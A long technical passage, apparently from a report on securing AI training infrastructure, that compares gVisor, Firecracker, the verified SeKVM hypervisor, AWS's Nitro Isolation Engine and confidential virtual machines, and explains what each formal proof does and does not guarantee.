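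gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and Linux. The Sentry is an ordinary process written in Go, a memory-safe language, and it handles every system call itself. If the program asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and Linux never receives the request. Some requests do need the host, and for those the Sentry makes its own calls from a short permitted list. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it can't open files on the host unless an option called directfs is on, and it can't create network sockets there unless the sandbox uses the host's networking. To escape, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The evidence that this is difficult comes from the design, coding rules and continuous fuzzing, and includes no proof.

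In a Firecracker microVM, the program's system calls go to the microVM's own kernel. The processor returns control to KVM only on certain events. KVM handles some of these and passes others to a Firecracker process, which emulates a disk, a network card and a few other devices. Each process serves exactly one microVM, according to the blog of Kani (2022), a tool for checking Rust programs. According to the project's page on Lib.rs, a directory of Rust software, a helper called the jailer starts the process with few privileges, and filters limit the system calls each of its threads can make. A microVM starts in about 150 milliseconds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses Firecracker to run customers' code in Lambda and Fargate.

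| Layer | What receives the program's system calls | What has to hold against an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's Linux kernel | The host kernel |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The kernel feature that intercepts system calls, and either the Sentry or the host calls open to it |
| Firecracker microVM | The microVM's own kernel | KVM, and either Firecracker or the filters and host kernel around it |

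All three also rely on the processor, and none of them by itself stops side channels. gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but warns against assuming that virtualization hardware alone makes a system safer, because the code that imitates devices can be more complex than a simple system call. Amazon's engineers concentrated their checks of Firecracker on this device code.

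### What a bounded check guarantees

Firecracker is written in Rust, whose compiler prevents many memory errors. The compiler does not rule out crashes or wrong results, and programmers can bypass some of its protections in code they mark as unsafe. Kani looks for the remaining errors by bounded model checking, which automatically searches all executions up to a fixed size.

An engineer writes a harness, which resembles a unit test but leaves the inputs open. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, explain what happens next. The tool replaces each loop with k copies of its body, so that no loops remain, and translates the program into the formula

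P ∧ (¬c₁ ∨ ¬c₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬cₘ).

P describes every execution of the loop-free program, and c₁ to cₘ are the checks, including automatic checks for arithmetic overflow and out-of-bounds access. A solver searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe an input on which a check fails. If none exist, every check holds for every input the harness allows.

*KaPilot* (2026), a paper on generating Kani specifications with language models, gives the example of a function that measures a string's length by counting bytes until it reaches the zero that marks the end. The harness supplies an array of 32 arbitrary bytes, and Kani unwinds the loop 33 times. A successful check covers all 2^256 possible arrays but doesn't cover longer strings. If the function stored the count in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, it would fail on a string of 300 bytes, and Kani would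 still report success.

Kani does detect a loop bound that is too small. After the last copy of the loop body, it adds a check that the loop has finished. With a bound of 20, some 32-byte array would need another pass, and this check would fail. With a bound of 33 it succeeds, because the harness never supplies a string longer than 32 bytes. The check therefore doesn't cover the longer strings that real callers will supply.

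For some functions, a bounded check can cover every possible execution. Firecracker's rate limiter computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers, and Euclid's algorithm never needs more than 93 passes. A check with a bound of 94 would therefore be a full proof, but the solver had not finished it after an hour. Delmas and colleagues replaced the bound with induction, giving Kani a statement that is true before the loop and that every pass preserves. The check then took 0.54 seconds and covered all positive inputs. But the solver could not derive that the result divides both numbers, so the final specification guarantees only that the result is positive, which would also be true of a function that always returned 5.

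### What Kani checked in Firecracker

A 2023 post on the Kani blog, *Using Kani to Validate Security Boundaries in AWS Firecracker*, describes seven months of joint work that produced 27 harnesses. By 2026 there were 34, which took 21 minutes to run. Firecracker's developers run them on every code change. The published results cover two components.

The rate limiter stops one microVM from using more than its share of the disk or network. It works like a bucket that refills with tokens at a fixed rate, and the microVM spends one token for each byte it transfers. Let c be the time needed to produce one token, d the time since the last refill and n the number of tokens added. The refill is correct if

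0 ≤ d − nc < c,

which means that the limiter added every token due and no more. Kani can't model a real clock, so the engineers substituted a stub, a stand-in function, that returns any sequence of times that never runs backwards. The check thus covers refills at every possible moment, including those that a test could hit only by luck.

The engineers had already proved by hand that leftover time could not build up, and they expected Kani to confirm it, but Kani reported a violation. Suppose a bucket of two tokens refills in 3 nanoseconds, so each token takes c = 1.5 nanoseconds, and 11 nanoseconds have passed. The limiter adds 7 tokens, which account for 10.5 nanoseconds, but rounds this down to 10 when it moves its clock forward. The microVM can then use the other half-nanosecond a second time. The handwritten proof contained a mistake about rounding negative numbers. The engineers fixed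 the code by rounding up. The error had let a microVM exceed its limit by up to 0.01% in some cases, and it was the most significant of five bugs in the rate limiter.

The other component handles VirtIO, the standard by which a virtual machine exchanges requests with its emulated devices. The two sides communicate through queues in memory that the virtual machine can write to, so Firecracker must handle any contents. The harness fills this memory with arbitrary bytes. To keep the formula manageable, it fixes the queue at 256 entries, puts the queue's three parts at set addresses, uses a single memory region, and includes a stub that makes every address count as correctly aligned. Within these limits, Kani verified a rule about when Firecracker must notify the virtual machine that a response is ready. Separate harnesses for detecting crashes revealed that a virtual machine could crash Firecracker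 during startup by placing part of a queue in an address range reserved for devices. Each Firecracker process serves one microVM, so an attacker would have crashed only its own process.

Tests and fuzzing had missed both the rounding error and the crash. Delmas and colleagues report that in another Amazon project, Kani took 20 seconds to find a fault in a function that 16.8 million fuzzing runs had missed. The method finds real bugs, but the properties it established for Firecracker are much weaker than noninterference. They cover fair sharing, correct notifications and the absence of crashes and certain memory errors in the code that the harnesses reach.

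Kani also assumes that the code runs in a single thread. A Firecracker process has several threads, and a virtual machine with two virtual processors can change a queue while Firecracker is reading it. The harness allows memory to start with any values but not to change partway through. A successful check also depends on the stubs and on the harness's own assumptions. If those assumptions contradict each other, any claim passes, because no input satisfies them. Slides from the 2025 FOSDEM conference, which propose a similar notification proof for a shared Rust library, include a statement that guards against this by checking whether the solver can reach the important case.

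### Splitting KVM into a core and a remainder

KVM and the Linux kernel around it contain more than two million lines of code. At seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of C, a complete proof would need over 46 million lines. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) avoided this by changing KVM so that the property they wanted to prove no longer depended on most of the code. Their version, SeKVM, puts everything that needs access to virtual machines' private data into a small core called KCore. They treated the rest, called KServ, as if an attacker controlled it. KServ includes the whole host Linux kernel.

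KCore runs at an Arm privilege level above that of an ordinary kernel. When a virtual machine uses an address that has no memory behind it yet, the processor hands control to KCore, which saves the machine's registers where KServ can't reach them and requests a page from KServ. KServ chooses the page using Linux's memory management code, so KCore only has to check the choice. KCore checks that the page doesn't belong to another virtual machine and that none of KServ's devices can reach it, then removes it from KServ's page table and adds it to the virtual machine's. When the page becomes free again, KCore fills it with zeros before returning it to KServ.

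KCore has 3,800 lines of code, plus 10,100 from a cryptographic library that other researchers had already verified. The team changed or added about 1,500 lines in the rest of KVM. The conversion took one person-year, and the proof took two more. The proof has 32,700 lines, about nine for each line of KCore, and is written in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

### Noninterference with a hostile host

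The theorem has the same form as the one for the toy hypervisor. If two states look alike to A, they still look alike after any permitted step. Here A can be any virtual machine or KServ. The proof first shows that KCore refines a specification of the 20 requests and 5 kinds of fault it handles. It then shows that noninterference holds for this specification whatever KServ and the virtual machines do, so nobody has to prove anything about the Linux code.

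Devices complicate this, because KServ runs the network card. To send a secret, a virtual machine encrypts it and puts the result in a page it shares with KServ. If the secret is 7 in one run and 9 in the other, KServ reads different encrypted values, and the implication fails even though those values reveal nothing useful. Li and colleagues therefore replace the value KServ reads with the output of a "data oracle", a function that depends only on KServ's own state and may return any number. KServ then reads the same number in both runs. This is a form of declassification. It relies on the virtual machine to encrypt properly, so the theorem does not protect a machine that puts an unencrypted secret in a shared page.

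The noninterference proof revealed five bugs in earlier versions of SeKVM. In one, KServ could offer a large page made up of 512 ordinary pages, and KCore checked the owner of only the first. Some of the other 511 might already have belonged to a virtual machine, so KServ could use the bug to reach virtual machines' memory. Li and colleagues note that refinement alone can miss such bugs because the specification may be insecure.

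Multiple processors also required a stronger form of refinement. Suppose KCore has to map a virtual machine's address to page 5 but briefly maps it to page 6, which the machine doesn't own. Earlier refinement methods would have accepted this code, because the final page table is right and KCore holds a lock that keeps its other code from reading the wrong mapping. But the processor's address-translation hardware ignores locks, so the virtual machine, running on a second processor, could read page 6 before the correction. Li and colleagues therefore require the specification to include every intermediate page table the hardware could read. With this condition, they completed the first machine-checked security proof for a widely used hypervisor on several processors, a setting that seL4's proofs still don't cover.

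The protection slows virtual machines somewhat. On one Arm server, basic operations such as a call from a virtual machine to the hypervisor took 17 to 28% longer than on ordinary KVM. Most real applications ran less than 10% slower than they did without virtualization. Sending large amounts of data over the network slowed down the most, because the virtual machine has to call KCore to share each packet.

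The proof assumes that the compiler is correct, that the machine model is accurate and that the system starts in a good state with its keys stored safely. It excludes side channels. The proofs about C and assembly code are separate because there was no verified compiler for Arm multiprocessor code to link them.

### Processors that reorder memory operations

The 2021 proof used a model in which processors carry out memory operations one at a time and in program order, but real Arm processors reorder them to save time. Tao, Yao and colleagues show in *Formal Verification of a Multiprocessor Hypervisor on Arm Relaxed Memory Hardware* (2021) how this reordering can cause code that is provably correct on the simpler model to fail.

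In one of their examples, two processors each start a virtual machine and need a unique identifier for it. A lock makes them take turns by giving each a numbered ticket. Processor 1 holds ticket 4, processor 2 holds ticket 5, and the counter shows 4, so processor 2 should wait. But Arm allows it to predict that the wait is over and read the next free identifier before processor 1 has marked it as taken. By the time processor 2 checks its prediction, processor 1 has finished and the counter shows 5. The prediction appears correct, so processor 2 keeps the value it read, and both virtual machines receive the same identifier.

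A barrier, an instruction that operations may not move across, prevents this. Tao and colleagues did not redo the whole proof on a model with reordering. They identified six conditions under which the old one remains valid:

- The kernel protects its shared data with locks or similar methods.
- Barriers surround the protected code.
- The kernel never changes an existing entry in its own page table.
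- Anyone who uses a virtual machine's page table during an update finds the old mapping, the new one or a fault, whatever the order of the writes.
- After removing a mapping, the kernel issues a barrier and then clears the processor's stored copies of it.
- Other programs can't write to the kernel's memory, and the kernel's proof doesn't depend on what those programs do.

They proved that if a kernel meets these conditions, anything it can do on Arm's reordering model it can also do on the simple one, so a theorem that covers every behaviour on the simple model also covers every behaviour on Arm's. The general result took 3,400 lines of Coq, and showing that SeKVM meets the conditions took another 3,800. SeKVM's code needed no changes, because KCore uses Linux's lock, which already contains the barriers.

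The same work extended the proofs to eight versions of KVM, from Linux 4.18 to 5.5. Most changes to Linux fall in KServ, which has no proofs to update, so SeKVM is easier to keep current than a fully verified kernel. On a second server, whose processors can store few address translations, a basic call to the hypervisor took about twice as long on SeKVM as on ordinary KVM. Independent reviewers reproduced the paper's results, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, and the code and proofs are public.

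Whether the model matches the chips is a separate question, and it is hardest to answer for page tables. Simner, Armstrong and colleagues worked with Arm to study how reordering affects address translation. They write that earlier hypervisor verification had to make major simplifying assumptions about these effects. They explored several possible models and tested them on cases that included code from pKVM, a production hypervisor Google was developing.

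### Firecracker on a verified core

Running Firecracker on SeKVM might combine the two results, but this is hypothetical because the published SeKVM experiments used QEMU, another program that imitates devices. It would also take some engineering, because SeKVM's virtual machines need modified drivers that explicitly share each page with the host, and Firecracker would have to work with them.

Firecracker would be part of KServ in SeKVM. The theorem holds even if KServ is hostile, so no bug in Firecracker could expose one virtual machine's private memory to another. This is a substantial gain for the example cluster, because the process that scores a sandbox's results could run on the same computer even if Linux is not trusted.

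But the theorem shows that virtual machines are protected from the host, and a sandbox fleet also needs the host to be protected from them. Code in a sandbox could take control of Firecracker and then of the host's Linux kernel without contradicting the theorem. The attacker still could not read other virtual machines' private memory, but it could stop them from running, read any keys stored in the host's files, and send network traffic that the host's rules were supposed to block. From there it might reach the checkpoint store. Kani's checks make a takeover of Firecracker less likely, but they cover only a small part of it.

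| Component | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's rate limiter and VirtIO queues | Kani, with stubs and a fixed queue layout | Threads, other layouts, memory that changes during a call |
| Rest of Firecracker, the jailer and the system-call filters | Testing and review | Whether they contain an attacker |
| KCore | Coq proof of noninterference, on Arm | Compiler, machine model, side channels |
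| Host Linux and its drivers | None needed for other machines' memory | Protection of the host, its files and its network |
| Service that creates sandboxes and sets network rules | Testing | Whether each sandbox gets the right rules |

Clouds also do not run SeKVM, which is a research version of KVM for Arm. Its newest verified release is based on Linux 5.5, from January 2020, and the proof does not carry over to the x86 processors in most servers. A company that rents ordinary virtual machines for its sandboxes cannot install KCore, because KCore has to run at the hypervisor's privilege level, which the cloud provider's own hypervisor already occupies.

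The failures that Amazon's team reports from its live checks fall under the last row of the table. In one check, an unrelated program on the cluster could run commands inside sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked, because nothing restricted who could connect to the sandboxes. In another, all six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the service installed the rule that blocks it. Amazon has fixed both problems. A verified hypervisor would not have prevented either, because the configuration allowed the connections in both cases.

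## The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine: a proved component in a commercial cloud

A cloud provider, unlike its customers, can install a verified component at the hypervisor's privilege level. Amazon has done this with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS announced in December 2025 and released for general use in June 2026. The engine is part of the Nitro Hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines that customers rent through AWS's EC2 service. It is always on in servers with Graviton5, Amazon's 192-core Arm processor. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, no commercial cloud had deployed a formally verified hypervisor before. But the proof covers only the engine, so the design has to ensure that mistakes in the rest of the hypervisor cannot break the isolation.

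### A small component beneath the hypervisor

The Nitro Hypervisor has kept EC2's virtual machines apart since 2017. It also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and its developers did not design it for verification. AWS therefore moved the code that enforces isolation into a new component written in Rust, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates memory and processor time, and moves machines between servers. But it now has fewer privileges and can't access a virtual machine's memory or registers directly. To perform any operation that affects them, it must send the engine a request, called a hypercall, which the engine checks before acting. SeKVM divides KVM into a trusted core and an untrusted remainder in much the same way.

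The engine controls memory through what Arm calls the Stage Two translation tables. An Arm processor translates each address in a virtual machine twice. The machine's own kernel maintains the first table, which maps a program's address to a page number within that machine. The engine maintains the second, which maps that number to a physical page. For example, virtual machine A's kernel might map a program's address to A's page 3, and the engine's table might map that to physical page 7. A hostile kernel in A can rewrite the first table, but it can choose only among A's own page numbers. If the engine's table maps none of them to physical page 9, no program in A can reach page 9.

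In simplified form, giving A that page takes five steps:

1. The Nitro Hypervisor chooses physical page 7 and sends a hypercall to map it as A's page 3.
2. The processor switches to the engine, which runs with higher privileges.
3. The engine checks that A exists, that A's page 3 is unused and that no other virtual machine owns physical page 7.
4. If a check fails, the engine returns an error and changes nothing. Otherwise it records A as the owner and writes the table entry.
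5. The hypervisor resumes, knowing only whether the request succeeded.

When A shuts down, the engine erases page 7 before anyone else can use it.

The hypervisor's choice of page can waste memory but can't expose data. If attackers controlled the hypervisor and tried to map page 7 for virtual machine B while A still owned it, the check in step 3 would block the mapping. They could still stop A from running, because the hypervisor decides which machines get processor time. The security proofs therefore cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability.

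### Proving the Rust code correct

AWS's specification gives each function a contract. A precondition describes the states in which other code may call the function, and a postcondition describes the state afterwards. The contracts require total correctness, which means that a function called in any state satisfying the precondition finishes in a state satisfying the postcondition. A function that crashed, looped forever or wrote outside its memory would violate its contract, so one proof establishes functional correctness, termination, memory safety and the absence of runtime errors.

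Amazon Science's example is the call that a virtual machine uses to turn on one of its virtual processors. If a virtual processor makes this call to turn itself on, the call must be a mistake, because the processor has to be on already to make it. The contract requires the engine to return the error AlreadyOn and leave the rest of the system unchanged. The formal text is long even for this simple case, because it must also state that several earlier checks have succeeded.

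"Leave the rest unchanged" would be very tedious to write in ordinary logic, where each contract would have to list everything the function does not touch. AWS uses separation logic, a logic for programs that manipulate memory directly. In it, x ↦ v means that location x holds the value v, and P ∗ Q means that P and Q both hold and concern separate parts of memory. A toy contract for the mapping request would be

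{slot ↦ empty ∗ owner ↦ free} map {slot ↦ 7 ∗ owner ↦ A},

where slot is the entry for A's page 3 and owner is the engine's record for physical page 7. Separation logic has a rule that extends such a contract to a larger memory:

if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

If R describes B's page table, the rule implies that mapping a page for A doesn't change B's table. The rule applies only if the tables are separate, so the engineers have to show that they are separate when the engine creates them.

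The proof checks code against its contract by working backwards from the postcondition. At each instruction it computes the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the instruction succeeds and leads to the required result. Suppose a page table has entries 0 to 511, and code adds 1 to i and then reads entry i. The weakest precondition is i ≤ 510. If the contract's precondition guarantees only i ≤ 511, the proof fails at i = 511, where the code would read past the end of the table. Ordinary Rust would detect the bad index and stop the program. That is safer than reading the wrong memory, but hardly acceptable in a component that every virtual machine on the server relies on.

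Before proving anything about the engine, AWS had to give Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant it used, a mathematical definition of what Rust code does. It wrote one for μRust ("micro Rust"), a subset of Rust large enough to write the engine in. μRust omits features that complicate reasoning, such as dynamic dispatch, in which a program chooses which function to call at run time. A proof about such a call would have to cover every function it might reach. The definition is a "shallow embedding", which means that μRust programs are expressed directly in Isabelle's logic, with no separate layer representing their text. Isabelle also lets users extend its notation, so the engineers could write Rust-like code inside their proofs.

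In 2025, AWS published μRust, together with the separation logic and proof automation, as an open-source library called AutoCorrode, which other developers can use to verify their own low-level Rust. The approval program in a release gate would be a reasonable candidate if its developers were willing to stay within the μRust subset.

### Integrity, confidentiality and permitted releases

For the security properties, AWS wrote a second, more abstract specification in which each hypercall is a single step from one state to the next. A refinement proof connects this specification to the detailed contracts.

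AWS states integrity as a safety property: an operation on one virtual machine must leave the private state of every other unchanged. A single run that violates this requirement is enough to refute the property.

Confidentiality is a form of noninterference, a property that compares two runs. Amazon Science illustrates a violation with a program that changes a public register from 0 to 1 only if a private register holds 1. The program never copies the private value, but an observer can infer it from the public register. AWS proves that the engine's steps satisfy noninterference, except for permitted declassification.

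How much this guarantees depends on what the observer can see. The engine has to protect each virtual machine from the hypervisor as well as from its neighbours, so the proof needs an observer who sees more than a neighbour does. Becker, Chong and colleagues, who presented the proof at a 2026 conference, call their definition of the observer expansive and say it includes the monitoring of system actions.

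The list of permitted releases matters just as much. A virtual machine has to reveal some information to the hypervisor that runs it. When it turns on a second virtual processor, for example, the hypervisor needs that information to schedule the processor. Software in the virtual machine could then send messages to the hypervisor by turning processors on and off, and a theorem that permitted this release would not rule that out. If the list also included the contents of every register at every hypercall, the theorem would still be true but would protect very little. A reviewer should therefore read the list first. The reviewer should also check the refinement step, because code can leak a secret through any choice that the abstract specification leaves open, as in the earlier example of the free page.

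### Locks

On a server with 192 cores, two hypercalls can reach the engine at the same moment. If both checked that physical page 7 was free before either recorded an owner, A and B would both receive it. Locks prevent this. A rendezvous barrier makes several cores wait until all have arrived. It could be useful when the engine takes a page from A, since each core must discard its stored translations before the page goes to B.

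AWS verified these mechanisms separately. *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the December announcement, lists ticket locks, mutexes (another kind of lock) and rendezvous barriers, and names two tools, Iris and Verus. Iris is a separation logic framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, built on the proof assistant Rocq. Verus is an open-source tool that automatically checks Rust code against its specification. Parno (2026), in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, confirms that Amazon uses Verus on key components of the engine.

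Using several tools is sensible because each suits a different kind of problem, but Isabelle cannot directly use a theorem from Iris or Verus. Someone has to restate the result in Isabelle's terms, and a mistake there would make the combined result wrong even if every individual proof were valid. Arm's reordering of memory operations, which required extra proofs for SeKVM, is also a concern here. Amazon Science promised to explain in later articles how the verification handles concurrent code. An outside reviewer would want to know whether the proofs of the locks allow for reordering and exactly what the Isabelle proof assumes about the locks.

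### The size of the proof and how far it reaches

The Isabelle models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 in June 2026. For comparison, seL4's original proof had 200,000 lines, and seL4's proofs had reached a million by 2022. The engineers proved each module separately and then combined the results, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides by an AWS vice president. If the contracts between modules stay the same, a change to one module should not invalidate the proofs of the others. This matters because AWS intends to keep extending the product.

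The published descriptions of what the proof covers differ. The December announcement stated that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations", and gave virtual machine creation, memory mapping and the handling of aborts as examples. (An abort interrupts a virtual machine when it attempts an invalid memory access or the hardware reports an error.) At general availability in June, Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, limited the coverage to the hypercalls "for the core VM lifecycle", which start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Becker and colleagues give the most exact list, which also includes some calls outside that core:

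| Part of the system | State of the proof in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Core hypercalls for managing virtual machines | Proved in Isabelle/HOL |
| Guest power management and various utility calls | Proved in Isabelle/HOL |
| Handling of aborts | Proved for a subset |
| Locks and barriers | Proved separately with Iris and Verus |
| Management of PCI devices | Planned |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Planned |
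| Rest of the Nitro Hypervisor | Outside the proof, but subject to the engine's checks |

The wider and narrower claims probably describe the same kind of result. Becker and colleagues also use the phrase "all operations" in the same summary that lists the gaps, so it most likely means all the operations in the formal model. The proof also grew between December and June, so AWS probably did not have to withdraw anything. Still, a customer who read only the announcement could easily have concluded that the proof covered everything the engine does.

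The unproved parts matter because they run inside the engine with the same privileges as the proved parts. The proof of a hypercall assumes that certain invariants hold at the start, such as each private page having one owner. Unverified code could break one of these invariants, and the theorems would then not apply to what the engine did next.

PCI is the standard through which a server connects to devices such as network cards and GPUs. When a hypervisor attaches such a device to a virtual machine, some component must control which memory the device can reach. If an error in that component let B's device write to physical page 7, the device could change A's data even though every verified hypercall had behaved correctly. The virtual interrupt controller delivers signals from devices to virtual machines. If it sent A's signals to B, B would learn when A's devices were active.

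AWS plans to extend the proof to all the engine's major security-relevant components. For now, it relies on testing for the rest, including the bounded model checker Kani and property-based tests, which check a stated rule on many generated inputs.

### What the proof assumes

Amazon promised "mathematical certainty" about isolation when it announced Graviton5. Saidi was more careful, saying that the proof assumes, for example, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and leaving the details to a white paper on the engine.

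The first assumption means that the theorem applies to the Rust source code, but the server runs machine code. A compiler bug could remove one of the engine's checks without affecting the proof. Rust's rules prevent many programming mistakes, but they don't help if the compiler mistranslates a correct program. seL4's developers no longer need to trust their compiler on two processor architectures, because they can check its output.

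The hardware assumption is that the chip works as designed and that AWS's formal description of it is accurate. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that the proof includes a specification of the Graviton5 architecture. If that specification wrongly described when a processor discards an old address translation, A might keep access to a page after the engine had given it to B. AWS partly addresses this risk through conformance testing. Isabelle can turn some specifications into programs, which engineers can run to check whether the model behaves like the real system. These tests can reveal errors in the model but can't show that none remain.

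The way the proof works implies two further assumptions: Isabelle's account of μRust agrees with the Rust language, and the engine starts in a state that satisfies the invariants. The server's other computers also matter, because the proof covers only the engine. An EC2 server has a main board, which runs customers' virtual machines, and one or more Nitro Cards, which handle networking, storage and the commands that manage the server. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes these cards as self-contained devices, physically separate from the main board. The separation keeps a lot of complicated code away from the processor that customers share, but the proof does not establish that the software on the cards handles a customer's data correctly.

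### Timing and other side channels

None of the four properties that Saidi lists (confidentiality and integrity, functional correctness, absence of runtime errors, and memory safety) limits what a virtual machine can learn from timing. Noninterference covers timing only if the formal model includes a clock and the hardware state that affects timing. Integrity does not prevent timing interference either, because a virtual machine can slow its neighbour down without changing the neighbour's data.

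If two virtual machines on different Graviton5 cores share the chip's third-level cache, one could use the cache attack described for seL4 against the other. Both would stay within the pages that the engine has mapped for them, and neither would make a hypercall. Becker and colleagues' expansive observer sees the system's actions, so it would miss this attack, during which the system takes none.

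AWS seems to address some side channels through the way it allocates hardware. In November 2026 it launched Nitro Sandboxes, which run each workload in its own Firecracker microVM. According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), customers get half the computing power on processors whose cores can run two threads at once. This is probably because AWS leaves the second thread idle so that two sandboxes never use the same core at the same time. That would close side channels within a core, but not those through a cache that several cores share. A company worried that an attacker on the same server could steal its model weights could rent whole servers, though this is expensive.

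### What outsiders can check

When the proof was about a quarter of a million lines long, Isabelle checked it in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Anyone with the files could therefore confirm fairly quickly that the theorems follow from the definitions. Deciding whether the definitions are right would take much longer, because people with access to the files would have to read the specifications, which make up much of the text. These cover the processor, the Rust code and its intended behaviour, and the security properties.

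In January, InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS would let customers review the engine's code and proofs. In June, Saidi still described this as a plan, saying that "third parties" would get access but giving no date. Wilson's slides describe the white paper as open for public review, and AutoCorrode is publicly available. Outsiders have also worked with parts of the proof at *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a tutorial advertised by the programming-languages conference PLDI. It included exercises on proving confidentiality, with examples from the project.

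The slides also cite a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group among the independent evidence for the Nitro System. AWS announced the engine two years after that review, so the review supports the older architecture and can't be evidence about the proof. seL4's code and proofs have been public for years, and other researchers have built on them and checked them for faults. Until AWS gives reviewers similar access, customers must rely on its own account of the specifications and the list of permitted releases. They must also trust that the engine on their server is the version AWS verified.

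### Which parts of a training cluster it could protect

Most of the arithmetic in training takes place on GPUs or on specialised chips such as AWS's Trainium. Saidi says the engine is available on "all Graviton5-based instances", where an instance is a virtual machine of a particular type. The first two types, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose machines that compute on the Graviton5 processor. At an event in December 2026, AWS announced more Graviton5 types, including one for AI agents and one with up to 3 terabytes of memory, according to TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026). At the same event, it presented a new version of its Trainium3 chip and a system with 72 Nvidia GPUs, according to PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026). In its statements about the proof, AWS does not claim that it covers any Trainium or GPU instance.

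In April 2024, 20 months before AWS announced the engine, AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company as saying that its protection against access by its own staff applied to all Nitro-based instances, including those with Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. AWS was describing the Nitro System's general design, which gives operators no means of logging in to a server or reading a customer's memory, rather than the engine. If AWS later builds an accelerator server around a Graviton5 processor, the engine may well run on it, but a proof for that server would still need the missing part about PCI devices.

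The release gate needs no accelerator, so a company could run it on Graviton5 today. An M9gd instance has up to 11.4 terabytes of local storage, according to Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances*. A checkpoint with a trillion weights would fit easily, since it takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Within the limits of the proof, the engine would keep other customers and AWS's own hypervisor out of the gate's memory. The gate should still encrypt the checkpoint before writing it to disk or sending it over the network, because both routes lead through the Nitro Cards. The approval program would need its own proof, since the engine has no information about who approved which file.

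Sandboxes also run mostly on ordinary processors, but the engine separates only EC2 virtual machines. If a company puts 500 containers into one virtual machine, only Linux separates those containers. The company could instead rent a virtual machine for every sandbox. Amazon's training system peaked at 11,858 sandboxes, which at one core each would fill 62 servers with 192 cores each, and most of those cores would be idle most of the time between a model's actions. Nitro Sandboxes allow up to five sandboxes per virtual processor, so 13 machines with 192 virtual processors each might be enough. Despite the similar name, Nitro Sandboxes are Firecracker microVMs, and the published checks of Firecracker cover only its rate limiter and part of its device code.

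## Confidential virtual machines: proofs that do not trust the cloud operator

A customer who relies on the Nitro Isolation Engine has to trust Amazon, but a confidential virtual machine reduces the need to trust a cloud provider. The processor protects the machine's memory from the hypervisor and anyone who controls it, so the customer depends mainly on the chipmaker. A developer training in a rented data center could use such machines to keep unreleased weights from the provider's software and remote administrators. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX, and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Researchers have verified parts of the AMD and Arm designs, but their proofs assume that nobody tampers with the connection between the processor and its memory.

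### The hypervisor as the adversary

In the toy example, isolation depended on a hypervisor that maintained correct page tables. Suppose attackers have replaced the hypervisor. They can try to read any physical page, change the tables, and interrupt a virtual machine between any two instructions. They can also stop the virtual machine, which none of the three designs prevents.

AMD added its protections in stages. In the first version, SEV, the memory controller encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. A small security processor on the chip manages the keys, and the hypervisor has no access to them. The second version, SEV-ES, also encrypts the virtual machine's registers whenever the hypervisor takes control.

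The hypervisor can rearrange a virtual machine's pages even when they are encrypted. Suppose virtual machine A's page 3 is stored in physical page 7 and its page 5 in physical page 8. If the hypervisor changes its table so that A's page 3 maps to physical page 8, A gets the contents of page 5 when it reads page 3. The data still decrypts correctly because both pages use A's key.

SEV-SNP, the third version, prevents this with a reverse map table. For each physical page, the table records which virtual machine owns it, which of that machine's pages it represents, and whether the machine has accepted it. The entry for physical page 8 lists it as A's page 5, so an access through A's page 3 fails. The hypervisor can change the entry to A's page 3, but that clears the record of acceptance, so the access still fails. A must never accept a second physical page for an address that already has one,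 or the hypervisor could switch between the two.

### Releasing a key to a training job

Suppose the company stores an encrypted checkpoint with the cloud provider and keeps the decryption key on a server of its own. A training job on SEV-SNP could obtain the key in five steps:

1. The company builds a boot image that contains the training program and computes the hash that the image should produce.
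2. The hypervisor loads the image. The security processor encrypts the pages and computes a hash of them, called the measurement.
3. The virtual machine starts, creates a pair of encryption keys, and asks the security processor for an attestation report, a signed statement of what it has loaded. The report includes the measurement and a short field that the virtual machine fills with a hash of its public key and a random number from the key server.
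4. The key server checks the signature against certificates from AMD, compares the measurement with the expected hash, and confirms that the launch policy forbids debugging, which could let the host read memory.
5. The key server encrypts the checkpoint key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

The hypervisor carries all these messages. It can't forge the request for a report, because the virtual machine and the security processor share secret keys from launch, and it can't read the reply, because only the virtual machine has the matching private key. In Arm's design too, a remote party can check both the virtual machine and the platform before providing any secrets (*Sharing is caring*, 2026). The release gate could use a similar exchange before sending weights to a serving machine.

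A valid report identifies what the machine loaded, but that may not determine what the machine does next. If the training program reads a file from the provider's storage that specifies where to save checkpoints, the hypervisor could substitute a different file and receive the weights, and the measurement would still match. The image therefore has to contain or authenticate everything that affects where the weights go. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, point out that AMD's measurement covers only the launch, whereas Intel's and Arm's designs also have registers where a running machine can record software it loads later.

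The attestation protocol can have its own proof. *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* analyses the protocol for Arm CCA and Intel TDX, starting from the stage when a chip receives its keys.

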